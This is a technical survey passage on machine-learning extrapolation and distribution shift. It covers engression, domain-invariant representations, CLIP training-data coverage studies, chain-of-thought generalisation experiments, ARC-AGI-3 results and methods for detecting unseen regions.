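Statisticians usually write a noisy relation as $Y = g(X) + \eta$, which adds the noise $\eta$ to the output of $g$. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2025) instead uses $Y = g(X + \eta)$, which adds the noise to the input. For example, if a patient aged 64 has the body of a typical 70-year-old, her outcome contains information about $g$ at 70.

For example, let $g(x) = x^2$ and let $\eta$ be uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. The training inputs run from 0.5 to 1, so $x + \eta$ is never negative and $g$ is increasing over the values it takes.

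1. At $x = 0.5$, the 90th percentile of the outcomes is $(0.5 + 0.4)^2 = 0.81$.
2. At $x = 0.9$, the median outcome is also 0.81. Because $g$ always rises, equal outcomes imply equal shifted inputs, so the 90th percentile of the noise must be 0.4.
3. At $x = 1$, the 90th percentile of the outcomes is 1.96. The shifted input there is 1.4, so $g(1.4) = 1.96$, although no training input exceeds 1.

The same reasoning gives $g$ up to 1.5, the farthest point the noise reaches. Normally distributed noise has no such limit in theory, but few training cases have extreme noise values.

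If the noise acts after $g$, the method gives wrong answers. The same steps would then give 0.31 as the 90th percentile of the noise and 1.4 as the value of $g(1.31)$, which is really 1.71. This particular mistake can be detected from the training data, because repeating the steps from other inputs gives different values for the noise, but the data can't be used to check that $g$ keeps rising beyond the largest shifted input.

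The method needs the whole distribution of outcomes at each input, since an average would hide the percentiles. It therefore trains a network $T(X, \varepsilon)$ that turns features and a random number into a simulated outcome, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,|Y - T(X,\varepsilon)| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|T(X,\varepsilon) - T(X,\varepsilon')|$$

The first term brings simulated outcomes close to real ones. The second rewards differences between two simulations for the same input, which stops the network from producing the same value every time.

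*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) extends the idea to unseen combinations of features. The training data vary one feature at a time, as when a laboratory tests each drug on its own, and the model must predict the effect of several together. The model is the sum of a separate curve for each feature and one or more interaction terms of the form $g(\beta^\top X + h(\varepsilon))$, where $\beta^\top X$ is a weighted sum of the features and the noise $\varepsilon$ again enters before the nonlinearity $g$. The paper proves that single-feature data can identify the whole model if, among other conditions, the interaction part always rises or always falls with the noise.

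The method can extend predictions only to new combinations of values that each occur in the training data. For example, it could make predictions for two drugs together if a laboratory had tested each one separately, but not for a dose higher than any in the training data. Šola and colleagues' neural networks also don't enforce all the conditions of the proof. It is hard to tell from the training data whether the results depend on the number of interaction terms, so the researchers recommend checking this on test cases.

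Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, tested engression on two problems with known outcomes outside the training data. In one, the relation is $y = \cos(10x) + 0.5x$ plus a little noise. In the other, a model predicts the reading of one air-quality sensor from another, with training data only from the lower part of the first sensor's range. The table gives mean squared errors:

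| Method | Cosine, inside | Cosine, outside | Air quality, inside | Air quality, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 0.0002 | 2.37 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 1.40 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Engression | 0.51 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| WeightCaster | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The cosine function breaks both of engression's assumptions because it rises and falls and its noise acts after the function is applied. Engression couldn't fit it even inside the training range. On the air-quality data, however, engression's error outside the training range was less than a quarter of the Gaussian process's.

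Nzoyem's own method, WeightCaster, divides the training range into successive bands, fits a straight line in each, and learns a rule for how the slope and intercept change from one band to the next. It extrapolates by continuing to apply that rule. This assumes the rule still holds outside the training range, although Nzoyem describes the approach as free of inductive biases, meaning built-in assumptions. Its predictions were also about as confident outside the training data as inside.

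### Symmetries

Developers sometimes know that a change to the input, such as rotating a photograph of a cup, does not change the label. If a model can undo the rotation, it can turn an unfamiliar image into a familiar one and use the labels it already has.

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a model to recognize handwritten digits on noisy backgrounds. They trained it on rotations of up to 72 degrees in either direction and tested it on the full circle, in steps of 36 degrees. Besides a classifier, the model had an operator that acts on its internal representation of an image and corresponds to one step of rotation. Applying the operator repeatedly covers angles that never occurred in training. At test time, the model tried every possible angle and chose the one that made the image most similar to reference examples.

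An ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply outside the training angles, whereas the models with an operator were nearly as accurate at every angle. In another test, the researchers trained the models on images shifted either horizontally or vertically, and those with operators stayed accurate on most combinations of the two shifts. It made little difference whether the researchers fixed the operator in advance or let the model learn it from examples.

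Dinh and Deny left the digit 9 out of the experiment because a rotated 6 looks like a 9, so the assumption that rotation preserves the label fails for those two digits. Dinh and Deny also note that nobody has shown such methods to work outside the training range on large, complex datasets. For hospital B, no known transformation turns a 50-year-old into a 70-year-old with the same risk of illness.

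### Making two populations look alike

Another popular approach uses unlabelled deployment data to learn *domain-invariant representations*. Developers train a network to convert each input into an internal representation, and penalise it if training and deployment cases have different distributions of representations. They hope that a classifier trained on the representations of the labelled cases will then work in deployment.

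At hospital B, a network could satisfy the penalty by giving 70-year-olds the same representations as 50-year-olds. Every 70-year-old would then get a 50-year-old's prediction. Nobody has observed the outcomes that would show whether those predictions are right, and matching the representations adds no information about them.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) criticises the theory behind the method. The usual error bounds treat the representation as fixed, so they don't account for information that the network discards when it gives different inputs the same representation. The paper also argues that matching the distributions is often too strict a requirement. At hospital A, 80% of patients are 40 or over, compared with 40% in training. No representation that fully distinguishes the two age groups can have the same distribution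 in training and at hospital A, so a perfect match would lose some of the information that distinguishes them. Matching is unnecessary here because the training data already cover every patient at hospital A.

### Tests with known outcomes

The only direct way to test these assumptions is to leave a region of inputs out of training and compare the model's predictions there with the real outcomes. Andonovikj and colleagues did this with artificial data generated from $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$ plus a little noise. They trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested on inputs between 1.3 and 2.0.

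Their baseline was an *oblique* tree, which splits the data on weighted sums of features but still predicts a constant in each leaf. Without noise, no training outcome exceeds 6, while the test outcomes start at 7.8 and average 9.9. The tree's predictions were therefore too low for every test point, by an average of about 3.9 or more. Their alternative puts a Gaussian process in each leaf and uses it to predict outcomes for inputs far from that leaf's data. Its error was much smaller, and its predicted uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

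This confirms the problem with constant leaves, but the true relation was a plane, which even ordinary linear regression would have extrapolated almost perfectly. A separate benchmark on 20 real datasets is even weaker evidence, because it used ordinary cross-validation and the researchers chose each kernel by its error on the test data.

#### Ships

Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, provide a more demanding test. They predicted ships' annual fuel consumption from hourly tracking data and compared the predictions with figures that ships report under EU rules. They had 2,443 yearly records for dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as coal and grain, and 1,036 for container ships. Their models included:

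- the engineering formula behind official emissions estimates, in which engine power rises with the cube of speed;
- regressions that keep the formula's structure but estimate some of its constants;
- pure machine-learning models, both linear and tree-based;
- hybrids that add a machine-learning correction to one of the structured models, without letting the correction use speed.

Every model estimated on data from 2019 and 2020 predicted total reported consumption in 2021 to within a few percent. The original formula overestimated it by 6.5% for bulk carriers and 13.9% for container ships.

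Kasahara and colleagues then divided the ships into quarters by size, distance or speed, trained on three of the quarters and predicted the highest or lowest one. In a final test, they trained on one type of ship and predicted the other.

| Hidden from training | Models that did better | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest ships | Regressions based on the formula | Tree-based models, too low for the largest and too high for the smallest |
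| Longest or shortest distances | Regressions based on the formula, and models of fuel per mile | Other tree-based models |
| Fastest or slowest bulk carriers | Models that estimate the effect of speed from data | Models that fix the effect of speed by the formula |
| Fastest or slowest container ships | Models that fix the effect of speed, within about 10% | Unrestricted regression, too low for the fastest |
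| The other type of ship | The formula with two estimated constants, within a few percent | Pure machine-learning models, especially tree-based ones |

In the size results, the trees' predictions levelled off at both ends, as in the $x^2$ example. The models of fuel per mile did well on distance because they multiply their prediction by the distance travelled, which is also a functional form and suits this case.

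The change of ship type was large. Measured on the inputs that the most flexible models used, 90% of bulk carriers and all container ships lay beyond the distance that contained 95% of the training ships. A formula with only two estimated constants still worked in both directions between the two ship types.

One version of the regression required the engine to be most efficient at the load given in the engineering formula. Statistical tests rejected this constraint for both types of ship, and it slightly worsened the fit inside the training range. But it improved predictions outside that range, when the regression was fitted to one type of ship and applied to the other.

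These comparisons use total fuel consumption, so errors on individual ships can cancel out. In the 2021 test, the flexible models had the smallest errors on individual ships.

#### Ecosystems

*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from 207 towers around the world that record exchanges of carbon, water and energy between the land and the air. Most towers are in North America and Europe, but scientists need estimates everywhere. The models predict hourly values from 13 inputs, such as air temperature and satellite measures of vegetation.

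The benchmark has three tests of increasing difficulty: later years at familiar sites, 40 randomly chosen new sites, and the 40 sites with the highest average temperatures. The table gives the 90th percentile of errors across sites or site-years for water loss from soil and plants, so it shows how models perform in the harder cases. CORAL and MMD are methods for making representations of different sites more similar.

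| Method | Later years | Random new sites | Warmest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 6.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Plain neural network | 6.5 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Neural network with CORAL | 6.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Neural network with MMD | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| Linear regression | 8.1 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Constant prediction | 13 | 14 | 16 |

CORAL was no better overall than a plain network, and MMD was much worse. This is consistent with the objection to domain-invariant representations but doesn't prove it, because the relation between inputs and outcomes also changed. Soil and the plants beneath the canopy affect the measurements but aren't among the inputs.

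The boosted trees had the lowest hourly error at the warmest sites, which seems to contradict the shipping results. They did slightly worse than the plain network on weekly averages and on the average level of each site. Much of this test probably didn't require extrapolation. Cooler sites also have hot summer hours, so the training data may already have included the temperatures found at the warm sites. A test that holds out whole sites can therefore mix conditions the training data covers with conditions it doesn't, and good results on it don't show that a model can extrapolate.

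### Why new labels are only "often" necessary

A model can sometimes predict beyond its training data without new labels. A model trained only on bulk carriers predicted the fuel consumption of container ships within a few percent by using the physics of moving a hull through water instead of container-ship labels.

However, Kasahara and colleagues needed the outcomes for the other ships to tell which models had succeeded. The effect of speed in the engineering formula held up at the extremes for container ships but not for bulk carriers. Someone with data on only three quarters of a fleet would have had to choose between the models without those outcomes. So even when an assumption can replace new labels in training, a modeler may still need a few to check it.

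Hospital B has no formula for illness and age that is as well supported as the physics of ships. Its developers might assume a limit on how fast risk changes with age and use the resulting range for patients aged 66 or 67. For patients in their eighties, that range would be too wide to guide treatment, so the developers would need outcomes from patients of that age.

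## Large pretrained models: unseen inputs or wider coverage?

Large pretrained models have no recruitment rule, like the one in the hospital example, to show exactly where their training data stop. Their developers train them on hundreds of millions of images or vast amounts of web text. Some developers keep the data secret, and even the public datasets are too big for anyone to read. When such a model succeeds on inputs that look new, it may have extrapolated, or its training data may have included similar inputs.

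Researchers can separate the two explanations by removing the inputs in question from the training data, retraining the model and measuring how far accuracy falls. Many of these experiments use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on images paired with captions. CLIP converts each image and each caption into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the user provides no labelled examples, although the training data may have included many images of dogs.

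CLIP recognises objects in sketches much better than models trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs. CLIP's web training data include sketches, so sketches are not an unseen kind of input for it.

### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether close matches explain the result. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, then removed duplicates and added ImageNet, for a total of about 201 million images. They tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's objects.

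1. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using the angle between CLIP's image vectors as the measure of similarity.
2. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one.
3. They trained a new CLIP model on what remained.

This procedure removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and left no web image closer to a test sketch than the closest image in ImageNet. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on the sketches.

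The original model still classified sketches more accurately when LAION contained a near-duplicate (69%) than when it contained no similar image (35%). But close matches couldn't explain most of the 30-point advantage over ImageNet models, which the researchers attributed to the scale and diversity of the web data.

They also pointed out that the experiment could not measure performance in an unseen region, because sketches remained within the support of the training distribution. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects.

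### Training on photographs alone

Some of the same researchers then removed the whole style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or *renditions* (sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures). They trained classifiers on these labels to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the standard test sets, because some "rendition" tests contained photographs.

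The table compares CLIP models trained on equally large sets and tested on the cleaned images:

| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample, though it was slightly more accurate on natural images. More photographs improved both models, but on most rendition tests the first model's accuracy stayed near 0.4 times the second's as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

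The two papers draw different conclusions from the 2023 experiment. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used classifiers to find that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier pruned dataset, around 11 million, were renditions. They therefore say that their new result directly challenges their earlier conclusion. The measurements are compatible, because removing the nearest neighbours of each test sketch only thinned the training data around it, while removing all renditions came much closer to creating an unseen region. CLIP can perform well without near-copies of a test sketch, but it loses most of its advantage if it has no pictures in that style.

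Even the second experiment doesn't guarantee an empty region. The researchers set their classifiers to 98% precision, so about a million of the 57 million "natural" images could be something else. Some of the remaining 17.8% accuracy may come from these images. But 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of possible labels, so the model probably learns something from photographs that carries over to drawings.

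### Sketches of some objects but not others

The random LAION sample contained sketches of the tested objects and sketches of other objects, so it doesn't show which kind CLIP needs. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They trained CLIP on a base set consisting almost entirely of photographs, added pictures in chosen styles, and always tested on sketches of the same group of objects. Besides photographs and sketches, the styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles.

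| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects among the possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 27.1% |
| The other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The other styles and sketches of other objects among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The other styles and sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
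| The other styles and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by more than 10 points even with no new sketches, so variety in training can help a model on styles beyond those it trained on. Coverage still helped more, since the model trained on sketches of the tested objects did best.

One kind of partial coverage slightly hurt performance. Suppose the possible answers include both cats and dogs, but the training sketches show only cats. The model can then learn that a sketch means "cat", and this shortcut fails on a sketch of a dog. Kempf and colleagues tested this explanation by using sketches of objects that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose by about 8 points.

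The model failed on doodles even after training on all the other styles. The researchers found that the doodles shared few internal features with the other pictures, so the model had little to transfer.

### Counting how often a concept appears

Removing a style creates a gap that researchers can define, but most weak spots in web data are regions with few examples. To measure how much this matters, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test tasks and counted how often each appeared in five pretraining datasets. They counted a concept only when it appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model detected it in the image. Counting captions alone would have been unreliable, because the caption and image shared no concept in 5% to 36% of the pairs.

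Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency. If $n$ is the number of matching training pairs, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Each gain of $b$ points requires ten times as many examples, so a gain of $3b$ requires a thousand times as many. The researchers also found that over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets.

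A common concept is more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which might explain the pattern. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues repeated the analysis on a CLIP model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relation with frequency remained. It also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

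They then built a test called *Let It Wag!* from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap was smaller for higher-capacity models. Harder categories may explain some of the gap, since a kingbird is easy to confuse with other birds. The test also doesn't show what happens at a frequency of zero, because the formula has no value there. It does show that a "zero-shot" score is weak evidence of a model's ability to recognise concepts missing from its training data.

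### Reasoning in language models

The same question applies when a language model solves a new problem. It may have combined steps it learned, or its training text may have contained very similar problems. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which lets researchers examine the steps separately.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch so that all the training data was known. The problems used two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and an answer counted only if the whole chain was correct.

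| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same pairs as in the test | The same pairs | 100% |
| Both operations, but not this pair | A new pair | 0.01% |
| Replace twice | Replace, then move | 0% |
| Replace twice | Move twice | 0% |

In one test with a new pair, every model output had the right intermediate steps, but almost every final answer was wrong. Another test reversed the order of the operations used in training. The order doesn't affect the result, so the final answers were all correct, but the written steps were all wrong. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

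Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning depends on how far the test problems are from the training data. They support this with an error bound. If the loss never exceeds $B$ and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

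The bound can be the same whether coverage is thin or missing. With age groups as the only feature, $\Delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which is 0.4 for both hospital A and hospital B. With a training error of 9% and a very large sample, the bound is 89% for each, although reweighting works fully only at hospital A. Once $\Delta$ reaches 1/2, the bound is at least $B$, and no model's error can exceed $B$ anyway. The bound never shows that a model must fail, so the conclusion depends on the experiments.

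The blogger Sean Goedecke wrote that he did not think the paper was very good, and noted that the model had only about 600,000 parameters. But a revised version reports similar patterns in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters after fine-tuning, so size alone doesn't explain the results. The narrow training data are a bigger limitation, because a model trained on only two operations, in a few fixed combinations, can fit its training data without learning a general procedure for combining them.

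#### When the single steps are covered

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) obtained much better results with a different design in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on five operations such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. At each step, the model wrote down the current string and the operations still to do. They fine-tuned it on three-step problems and tested it on problems with up to nine steps.

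| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With written steps | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Answers only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

The researchers explain this by treating a long problem as repeated use of one learned step. The complete nine-step problem is new, but the model may have learned each of its steps. They prove that the error on the final answer is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps. If the steps in the test are distributed differently from those in training, the bound becomes

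$$R_{\text{final}} \le C\,k\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(R_i + d_i\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $k$ the number of tokens written per step, $R_i$ the error on training examples of step $i$, and $d_i$ a penalty for the shift in that step. Coverage of the single steps can therefore replace coverage of the whole problem. But if a step itself falls in an unseen region, the training data can't be used to estimate $d_i$.

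The accuracies suggest that the steps did shift. If every step were as reliable in nine-step problems as in three-step ones, and errors were independent, accuracy on nine-step problems would be about $0.993^3$, or 98%, but it was 79%. One reason may be that the early steps of a longer problem come with a longer list of remaining operations than any in the fine-tuning data.

In another test, Liang and colleagues included an operation only in one-step training problems. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. The training differed in several ways from that in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where the score on new pairs was near zero. Qwen3-4B had already learned from a large body of text that may have included similar operations, and the fine-tuning format kept track of the remaining work. Without that tracking, average accuracy on seven-step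 problems fell from 85% to 68%.

Other work also finds that success depends on the training examples and their format. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a model trained on problems of at most four steps could solve problems of up to eleven steps, given suitable training data. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested route planning on small maps and found that accuracy under severe shifts depended on how the training examples described each step. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) defines reasoning error for test problems whose support does not overlap with that of the training problems.

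### Games built to be new

Nobody outside the companies can run removal experiments on the largest commercial models, because that requires the training data and an enormous amount of computing. Another approach is to test the models on newly written problems. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and observing the results, and the score depends on both success and the number of actions taken. Humans can solve all of the games.

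When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, Astra scored 99.9%.

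These scores make it hard to argue from the failures of small models that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems. They also show that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the training data lacked something. Astra's training data were the same in every test, but its score with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the other harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

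We can't tell from the two scores alone whether Astra extrapolated. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on the model's ability "to navigate and solve novel environments". The environments are novel in that the scored games are not public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their solutions. But a new game can combine familiar parts, such as mazes, moving guards and rotating objects. ARC Prize has also published other games in the same format, and developers could have trained on those or on imitations of them. The rise since March may therefore come partly from wider coverage and partly from better reasoning.

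The games also give the player information about the unfamiliar region during the test. Astra recorded the rules it discovered in a compact notation and used them to plan its next actions. A model that has to predict a 70-year-old's illness without ever learning what happened to anyone that age gets no such information. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and narrow in scope, unlike most real problems, and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

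### Supplying the missing examples

If a pretrained model fails in some region, its users may need only a few examples from that region to correct it. *Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a model on new labelled data. Zhao and colleagues found that their models quickly learned a new combination of operations when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. In the 2024 image experiments, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so wide coverage elsewhere can make each new example more useful.

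The letter problems are an especially easy case because each follows a fixed, noise-free rule. Illness is much less predictable, so a few older patients would reveal little about the risk at their age. Kempf and colleagues found that the number of test-style images needed to close the remaining gap in their experiments tended to grow linearly.

Users can also put labelled examples in the prompt, which is known as *in-context learning*. The model's parameters stay the same, but its prediction for a new case also depends on the examples. This works best if pretraining has narrowed the possibilities. In the earlier task with four coloured squares, for example, if pretraining had left only the repeated pattern and the checkerboard as possibilities, one labelled point from the right-hand side would be enough to identify the correct one. If many other patterns were still possible, the model would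 need more points.

Both methods reduce the number of labels a user needs, but the user still has to obtain those labels. Hospital B could put the records of twenty patients over 64 into a prompt instead of retraining its model, but it would first have to find out which of those patients fell ill.

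## Finding out which kind of shift has occurred

The developers at hospital B know which patients their training data leave out because a recruitment rule excluded everyone aged 65 and over. Many developers have no such rule and must judge whether reweighting can correct the shift from a training sample and some unlabelled deployment cases.

The samples alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred, because support is a property of the distributions they were drawn from. Suppose a training sample of $n$ patients includes nobody over 64. If the true share of patients over 64 is $q$, the chance of drawing none is $(1-q)^n$, which is about 5% when $q = 3/n$. With 1,000 patients, the developers can rule out only shares above roughly 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 patients the limit falls to 0.03%, but it stays above zero at any sample size.

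A share of 0.03% would still give each older patient a weight of 1,000 at hospital B, so whether the share is tiny or zero hardly matters for reweighting. It matters much more for the next step, because recruiting more people in the same way will eventually bring in older patients if they are merely rare, but never will if a rule excludes them. The developers can tell which is true only if they know how the researchers collected the data.

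### Tests for any difference

A *two-sample test* measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Weimer (2019), in *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, lists the usual choices. The t-test compares averages, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of a single feature. The second test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative shares:

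| Share of patients | Training | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Under 65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The largest gap is 40 percentage points for both hospitals, at age 40. With samples of the same size, the test therefore gives the same result for both, although only hospital B has an unseen region. Fang and colleagues point out in a footnote that a test that works properly should detect any difference between the distributions, whether or not the support has changed.

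Weimer adds that detecting a shift does not show how well the model performs, since many shifts do no harm. Unnecessary features add false alarms. The tests also miss any concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because detecting it requires labels from deployment. Some methods substitute the model's own predicted labels, but Weimer warns against claiming to have detected concept shift that way.

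### The problem of many features

With one feature, it is easy to see whether a new case lies among the training cases. With several features, a natural check is whether it lies inside the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training point. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of $N$ others approaches 0 if $N$ is below

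$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and approaches 1 if $N$ is above it. For $d = 100$, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

They found the same pattern in real images. They passed the images through a trained network, picked some of the 512 numbers it produced for each image, and counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images:

| Dataset | Training images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
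|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues call any prediction outside the hull extrapolation. They conclude that current models nearly always extrapolate, and that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do. This differs from the extrapolation that concerns hospital B, because the test images in these datasets are meant to come from the same source as the training images. They therefore belong to a covered region even when they lie outside the hull. A point can also lie inside the hull but in an unseen region, as a 45-year-old would if a study admitted only people under 30 or over 60.

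Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a few dimensions are enough to describe the activity in a network's last hidden layer. In that smaller space, most test points do lie inside the hull. But Bonnasse-Gahot agrees that being inside the hull doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion.

Overlap between the two distributions also becomes harder to achieve as features accumulate. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study a condition called *strict overlap*. They compare people who did and didn't receive a treatment, but the mathematics is the same for a training sample and a deployment sample. In the notation used earlier for pooled samples, the condition is

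$$\eta \le P(t=1|x) \le 1-\eta$$

for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. With samples of equal size and $\eta = 0.1$, it means that no importance weight exceeds 9.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose every feature is an independent yes-or-no fact, true for 50% of training patients and 60% of deployment patients. Each feature alone gives a weight of 1.2 or 0.8, and the weights multiply:

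| Number of features | Largest weight | Approximate effective size of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 6,800 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 83 million | 200 |

Every combination of answers has positive probability in training, so adding features never creates an unseen region. With 100 features, though, reweighting would waste about 98% of the data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ stays fixed and the features aren't strongly correlated, the average difference between the two groups' feature means must shrink to zero as the number of features grows. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a strong requirement for studies with many features.

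However, if the two groups differ only through some summary of the features, overlap in that summary is enough. For example, if age alone accounts for every difference between the study and the hospital, the developers only need to check for overlap in age.

### Coverage depends on the description

Coverage is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which features describe a case. Suppose hospital B's developers replaced age in the model with blood pressure, kidney function and weight. Many 70-year-olds have values that are common among people in their fifties, so much of the unseen region would seem to disappear. But if age affects the illness in ways those measurements don't capture, patients with the same measurements would have different risks in the study and at the hospital, so the gap in coverage would have become a concept shift.

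Adding features has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of patients taking blood thinners. If the developers choose features that make both problems look small, they can't assume that the problems have gone away.

### Checks on individual inputs

The simplest check records the minimum and maximum of each numerical feature in the training data, and the values that appear for each categorical feature. It flags any new case with a value outside these ranges or lists, such as a 70-year-old at hospital B or a patient with an unfamiliar blood type code. It misses gaps inside a range and missing combinations of values, such as the 60-year-old smokers in the earlier example. A single age mistyped as 640 in the training data would effectively remove the upper limit for age.

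Checking whether each feature falls within its training range also produces false alarms when there are many features. A new patient from the same source as the $n$ training patients has a $2/(n+1)$ chance of falling outside the training range on any one continuous feature. With 1,000 training patients and 100 independent features, about 18% of such new patients would fall outside at least one range.

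#### Distance to the nearest training case

A second kind of check measures how far a new case lies from the closest training case. Ecologists have developed this for maps, where they measure something at scattered sites, such as the number of worms in the soil, and use a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, point to a global map of soil nematodes that includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although the training data had no samples from either region.

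The model's own uncertainty estimates may give no warning of this. Meyer and Pebesma show a random forest, an average of many decision trees, whose prediction intervals keep the same width outside the training range. They propose a *dissimilarity index* instead:

1. Divide each variable by its standard deviation in the training data, so that all variables have comparable scales.
2. Multiply each one by its importance in the trained model, so that irrelevant variables hardly count.
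3. Measure the distance from the new location to the nearest training point, and divide it by the average distance between training points.

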